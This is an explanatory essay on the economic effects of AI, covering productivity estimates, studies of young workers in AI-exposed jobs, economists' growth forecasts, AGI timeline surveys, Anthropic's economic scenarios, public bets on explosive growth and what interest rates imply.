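Surveys of working hours allow a rough estimate of how much using AI could have raised productivity. By the second quarter of 2026, Americans used AI in 6.3 per cent of their work hours, according to Bick and colleagues. If AI made them 25 per cent more productive in those hours, and they used the time saved to produce more, output per hour would be about 1.6 per cent higher than without AI. That is a little over 0.4 percentage points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT came out.

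Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported far less, 0.29 per cent in total over three years, or about 0.1 points a year. Both figures are larger than Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.07, but neither would account for most of the extra point of growth since 2023.

### How large a gain would be visible

An effect of 0.1 or even 0.4 points a year is too small to find in national productivity figures. From the start of 2024 to mid-2026, quarterly growth in business output per hour typically differed from its average by about 2 percentage points (the standard deviation of the ten annualised rates that BLS reports). Averaging over more quarters reduces this noise, but only with the square root of their number. For a conventional test at the 5 per cent level to detect a lasting rise in growth four times out of five, the rise has to be about

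2.8 × 2 / √(number of quarters).

| Data since growth rose | Smallest rise the test would usually detect |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8 points |
| 3 years | 1.6 points |
| 5 years | 1.3 points |
| 10 years | 0.9 points |

The figures in the table are optimistic because the calculation treats the quarters as independent and assumes that we know how fast productivity would have grown without AI. We don't know that rate, and choosing 2.1 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent changes the answer by 0.6 percentage points.

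The computer boom raised growth by about 1.3 percentage points, so it would have taken about five years to confirm in this way, roughly half the time it lasted. The gain Acemoglu forecasts would take centuries to detect. A gain of 0.4 points would eventually make a country much richer, but it would still not be clear after ten years. If growth jumped to 20 per cent, one quarter of data would be enough to show it.

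The lack of a clear AI effect in these figures is good evidence that explosive growth has not begun, though hardly anyone claims it has. The figures are consistent both with AI having no effect and with AI already adding several tenths of a percentage point a year.

### Few new jobs, but little unemployment

American employers have almost stopped adding jobs. They cut 6,000 in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 86,000, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*. Such figures are provisional, and in the same release the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate for September from 60,000 new jobs to 3,000.

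Output has risen with almost no new jobs, as one would expect if AI were replacing people. But unemployment was only 4.0 per cent in November and has hardly moved since late 2024. Li concludes that the supply of workers has slowed along with demand for them. When fewer people look for work, employers can stop adding jobs without leaving more people unemployed.

Two other figures are more consistent with AI displacing workers. Financial firms, which are heavy users of AI, have cut 129,000 jobs since May 2025. Workers' share of business output was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. However, that share has been falling slowly since about 2000, so AI can't have started the decline.

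### Young workers in exposed jobs

National totals could also hide losses in particular groups. The best-known evidence of this comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a payroll-processing company.

The researchers followed the same firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They matched each job title to an occupation and sorted the occupations into five groups, using GPT-4's ratings of how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could help with.

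They found no general loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81,

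so employment in exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace. About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, which means that it would be wrong to say that AI has eliminated 19 per cent of young people's jobs. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations have no comparable gap.

Firms mostly reduced their employment of young workers by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing more, and base pay has hardly changed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to support their own work. Employment of young workers also fell in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers rose in those that rely on practice. Language models are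 trained on textbooks, so this is roughly the pattern one would expect if AI were the cause.

### Other explanations

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the gap when the first version of the paper came out in August 2025. Higher rates from 2022 on made firms more cautious about hiring, and technology companies had hired many young programmers during the pandemic. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and all computer occupations.

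Lambert and Schindler (2026) offer remote work as another explanation. Work that people can do at home is mostly computer work, which is also what AI does best. Managers may find it harder to train beginners they rarely meet, so firms that moved to remote work might prefer experienced staff whether or not they used AI. The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for remote work, partly using Lambert and Schindler's own data. That weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because such adjustments are unreliable when two causes overlap so much. Jobs where the two don't overlap, such as AI-exposed jobs that people do on site, are more informative.

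Education is harder to account for. The gap shrinks when the researchers compare occupations that require similar schooling, perhaps because the market for graduates has weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be replacing the skills graduates learn, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the fall in hiring to AI. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other studies found similar falls in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released on November 30 that year, so it cannot explain a decline that started earlier. In the ADP data, exposed and less exposed jobs had already diverged during the pandemic, but they had returned to roughly their earlier relationship by November 2022.

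The sample may exaggerate the gap, because it contains too many large firms and too many exposed occupations. National surveys show a smaller difference. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, also acknowledges that estimates adjusted for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The headline figure in the study's first version, 13 per cent, was an estimate of this kind. The added sensitivity weakens the evidence, because without that adjustment the gap could simply reflect poor business at firms that employ many young people in exposed jobs.

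There is fairly strong evidence of a shift against young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI caused most of it. AI probably caused some of it, because the shift varies with age and with how people use AI, and neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce those differences.

### Danish pay records

"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects", a 2025 paper by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, compared how pay and hours changed for Danish workers who used chatbots and those who did not. It combined surveys from late 2023 and 2024 with the Danish government's linked records of nearly everyone's employer, hours and pay. The surveys covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and teachers.

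AI users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation they studied. Their confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

The Danish results are good evidence that chatbots, in their first two years, had little effect on the pay of people with jobs. They are poor evidence about graduates looking for work in 2026, because comparing people who already have jobs cannot show how many beginners a firm decided not to hire, and because the surveys predate the coding agents of 2025 and 2026. The results therefore contradict the American findings less directly than they seem to.

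### Telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, connecting telephone calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940 the telephone company AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the national network, one city at a time. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found in "Answering the Call of Automation" (2024) that after a city switched over, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

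Nothing in the AI data is that abrupt. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs has fallen by about 3 per cent a year since November 2022. At that rate it would halve in about 21 years, close to the time AT&T took to convert half its network. Even if AI caused the whole decline, displacement in the most affected group would so far be about as fast as telephone automation was nationally. But the exposed jobs make up a large part of office work, while AT&T was replacing a single occupation.

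The losses fell on women who were already operators. Ten years later, they were more likely to have a worse-paid job or none. Women who entered the labour market afterwards were as likely to work as earlier entrants had been, because jobs for secretaries and restaurant staff were growing. With AI, by contrast, experienced workers have so far kept their jobs and newcomers have fallen behind. Whether those newcomers find equally good work elsewhere will matter more than the size of the gap.

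### How many lost jobs would raise unemployment

The American labour force has about 170 million people, so half a percentage point of unemployment is about 850,000 people. If a displaced worker needs five months to find a new job, AI would have to displace 170,000 people a month, or two million a year, to keep unemployment half a point higher. Employers already lay off about 1.6 million people a month. AI could therefore increase layoffs by a tenth and raise unemployment no more than an ordinary slowdown does.

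Competition from Chinese imports badly damaged American factory towns, but at a far slower rate. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three co-authors estimated in 2016 that it eliminated between 2 and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011, at most about 200,000 a year. This had little visible effect on the national unemployment rate, which was only 4.6 per cent in 2007. Economists found the damage by comparing areas whose factories competed with Chinese goods with areas whose factories did not. The best-known comparison appeared in 2013, more than a decade after the losses began.

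## What forecasters, bettors and markets expect

It may take a decade to confirm a modest gain from AI in national statistics. Meanwhile, economists have forecast the size of the gain in surveys, a few people have bet on it, and interest rates on long-term bonds give a rough idea of what investors expect.

### Economists expect growth of 2.5 per cent

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

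Everyone first forecast American GDP growth based on all their expectations, then forecast it again assuming that AI would reach a certain level by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory, all as cheaply and reliably as a person. The economists on average gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance, a "moderate" one 47 per cent and a "slow" one 39 per cent.

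The table shows each group's median forecast of average annual growth. The last column gives the range from the group's median 10th percentile forecast to its median 90th.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid AI | Range for 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
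| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The rapid-AI forecasts for the late 2040s are surprisingly low, since by then the world would have had cheap machines that outdo people at most tasks for 15 years. The economists mostly cited slow adoption, as happened with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The researchers had told them that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. Even so, growth of 3.5 per cent would require those obstacles to last for a very long time. Growth could also surge in the 2030s and fade by 2045, but the researchers did not ask about that possibility.

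Respondents saw historical figures before they answered. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports the researchers' caution that people may have started from a familiar number and adjusted too little.

Only two of the 69 economists came from the list of well-known economists, and 63 per cent had never published in one of the top five journals, although the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title (2026) calls them "leading economists". About 3 per cent of the experts invited completed the survey. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' answers for experience and region, which made little difference.

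On jobs, the researchers asked economists about the participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It was 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025, and the median economist expects 58.3 per cent by 2050, or 55 per cent with rapid AI. The researchers attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI, based on a comparison of the slow and rapid scenarios. The economists' combined forecasts give participation about a one-in-seven chance of falling below 45 per cent with rapid AI.

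Karger and colleagues found that most of the variation in long-run forecasts came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy. This contradicts Cunningham's earlier argument that economists disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Better AI models alone may therefore not bring these forecasters much closer together.

The Kent Clark Center, which regularly polls prominent economists, has asked them whether AI will have a "substantially bigger impact" on income growth than the internet has had. According to Karger and colleagues, most of the centre's American panel agree that AI will raise productivity but are unsure by how much.

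### 2028, 2050 or 2116

Forecasts of when AI will match people differ by decades, partly because they concern different events.

| Who forecast it | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a text-only Turing test, a language test and a school maths exam, and learns a video game | 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "General" AI: one system passes a two-hour Turing test and tests of knowledge and programming, and assembles a model car | 2032 |
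| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

Metaculus is a public forecasting website. The two dates from AI researchers come from one survey of 2,778 people by the research group AI Impacts. One version of the question asked about machines doing every task, and the other asked about machines doing every occupation. The median answers were 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Either date should therefore carry little weight by itself.

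*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition used for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The AI must be on sale, outperform the professional on at least 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The experts' median forecast of 2050 assumes that this happens, as does their 25 per cent chance of its happening by 2039. Multiplying 25 per cent by 80 per cent removes that assumption and gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was slightly earlier, at 2047.

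Experts on the panel also gave a 35 per cent chance that AI's importance in 2040 would resemble that of electricity, and another 35 per cent chance that it would matter at least as much as agriculture. Those are large claims next to a growth forecast of 2.5 or 3 per cent, although the two surveys asked different people.

The Forecasting Research Institute once misread its own question. It had asked what percentage of panellists would later choose each scenario for AI progress as the best match to reality, but it reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after a reader pointed out the mistake.

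The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone, an AI system that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. In an April 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. The coding milestone could arrive long before AI meets the panel's definition, which also covers lawyers, teachers and managers.

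### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* calculates how the economy would look in 2030 under different assumptions about AI. It gives no dates for AGI and no probabilities for its scenarios. Korinek wrote the paper with Charles Jones, whose work on weak links appears above, and three others. The model comes from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of a company that sells AI.

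| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use it for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Office, sales and professional jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
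| Unemployment among those workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The core of the model resembles Acemoglu's formula. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 per cent of tasks, people use it for 40 per cent of that work, and the gain is 0.45 in logarithms, which is the 57 per cent in the table. Labour earns 60 per cent of income, so total factor productivity rises by about

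0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.032,

or 3 per cent. Extra investment accounts for most of the remaining rise in GDP.

The 15 per cent growth comes from Korinek and his co-authors' assumption that AI becomes able to do most office and professional work and that people quickly use it for about half, not from an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the extreme economy as "likely driven by recursively self-improving AI systems", but in the model, faster research raises the level of technology by only 0.6 per cent by 2030. The model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot show whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

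The job figures also depend on how fast pay adjusts. If office and professional pay could fall freely in the extreme scenario, unemployment among those workers would be only 2.6 per cent, but they would earn 42 per cent less than without AI.

The institute also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. It then ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 who completed every question. The median result was growth of 5.3 per cent in 2030, with half of the results between 3 and 10 per cent. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public for a growth rate directly, the median for 2025–29 was 2.4 per cent. The periods differ, but a gap this wide suggests that people do not work out what their views on AI imply for the economy, or that the model predicts too much growth from optimistic answers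 about AI.

### A bet on 15 per cent

In August 2026 Moll and another sceptic, Andrew Ho, made a public bet with three people who think explosive growth is more likely. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho.

Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 per cent above its previous peak. That peak must be at least a year old and the highest level ever reached, so a rebound from a recession does not count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. The bet ends as soon as a quarter qualifies, and the loser pays in inflation-adjusted dollars. MacAskill's winnings would go to charity.

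At four-to-one odds, the bet breaks even if explosive growth has a 20 per cent chance. Each side accepted those odds because it thought they were favourable, so 20 per cent is not a probability they agreed on. MacAskill's side would win in a world where almost everyone was getting richer and an extra $40,000 mattered less, which is a reason to demand better odds than its beliefs alone would require.

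Under Anthropic's extreme scenario, MacAskill would win the bet by early 2030. But Moll could win even if AI transformed the economy, because growth of 10 per cent a year for seven years would almost double GDP per person without meeting the bet's condition. The outcome will therefore test the forecast of explosive growth, but it will provide little evidence about whether AI changes the economy faster than the internet did.

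An earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, runs until 2043. Barnett wins if world output or world energy consumption in any year exceeds its previous peak by 30 per cent.

### What interest rates imply

Far more money is at stake in the bond market. In a 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and some would rather borrow. Lenders would then have to offer less money or demand more for it. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. In the standard model:

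real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 per cent, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 2 per cent gives a real interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 20 per cent gives 21 per cent.

Actual rates are far below that. Thirty-year inflation-linked American government bonds paid about 1.5 per cent when the post appeared and about 2.5 per cent in late 2025. According to Chow and colleagues, rates could be low either because transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or because markets are badly wrong about it.

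However, long-term rates say less about small probabilities than the argument suggests. If everyone is either fabulously rich or dead in 30 years, a fixed payment at that date is worth almost nothing to the person who receives it. An investor who gives this a 20 per cent chance would pay about 20 per cent less for the bond, which raises its yearly return by

−ln(1 − 0.20) / 30 = 0.0074,

or 0.7 percentage points. A 50 per cent chance would add 2.3 points, and a 90 per cent chance 7.7. A rate of 2.5 per cent is therefore strong evidence that investors are not confident of an explosion, but it is compatible with a 20 per cent chance of one by the 2050s. The rise of about one point since early 2023 is even roughly what a 26 per cent chance would add, although heavy government borrowing is a more obvious cause.

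Ten-year bonds are a better test of the fastest forecasts. A 20 per cent chance of an equally extreme change within ten years would add 2.2 percentage points to their yield, but in late 2025 they yielded a little under 2 per cent in total.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only made today's goods cheaper, extra money would matter less to people in the future, as the argument for higher rates assumes. If it brought a treatment that added 30 healthy years of life, people might save heavily to afford it, which would push rates down.

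People might also save more because they fear losing their wages to AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over workers' income and the richest households end up controlling the most AI. In this model, competition for wealth raises interest rates substantially, though one might expect it to lower them. If the model is right, today's rates are even harder to reconcile with a general expectation of transformative AI.

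Investors may not be paying attention to AI. A trader who thinks interest rates are too low can bet on a rise, but may have to wait many years for other investors to agree, and the profits would be useless if AI killed everyone. Bond prices are still informative because they reflect the expectations of many investors with strong reasons to predict long-term growth correctly, but few of these investors have any special knowledge of AI.

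### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent, according to Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

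The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters on 38 questions, settled by mid-2025, about AI and other risks.

Later forecasts were also too low. In late 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel expected the best AI model to solve 14 per cent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, while no earlier model had solved more than one. In spring 2026 experts expected the longest time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year.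 METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey ended.

Forecasters have also predicted progress too early, especially in what AI would do outside tests. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In March 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. More than a year later, his own company, Anthropic, put AI's share at over 80 per cent.

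Ray Kurzweil made one of the few economic growth forecasts that are old enough to check. Around 2001 he argued that accelerating technology would soon let the American economy grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that growth averaged only about 2 per cent from 2002 to 2024, even though computers improved enormously.

Most forecasts of AI's economic effects are too recent to judge. In 2025 Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within five years. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, so reaching that range by 2030 would require a very sharp rise. But Anthropic's extreme scenario also requires such a rise, and almost all of the change in it comes after 2027.
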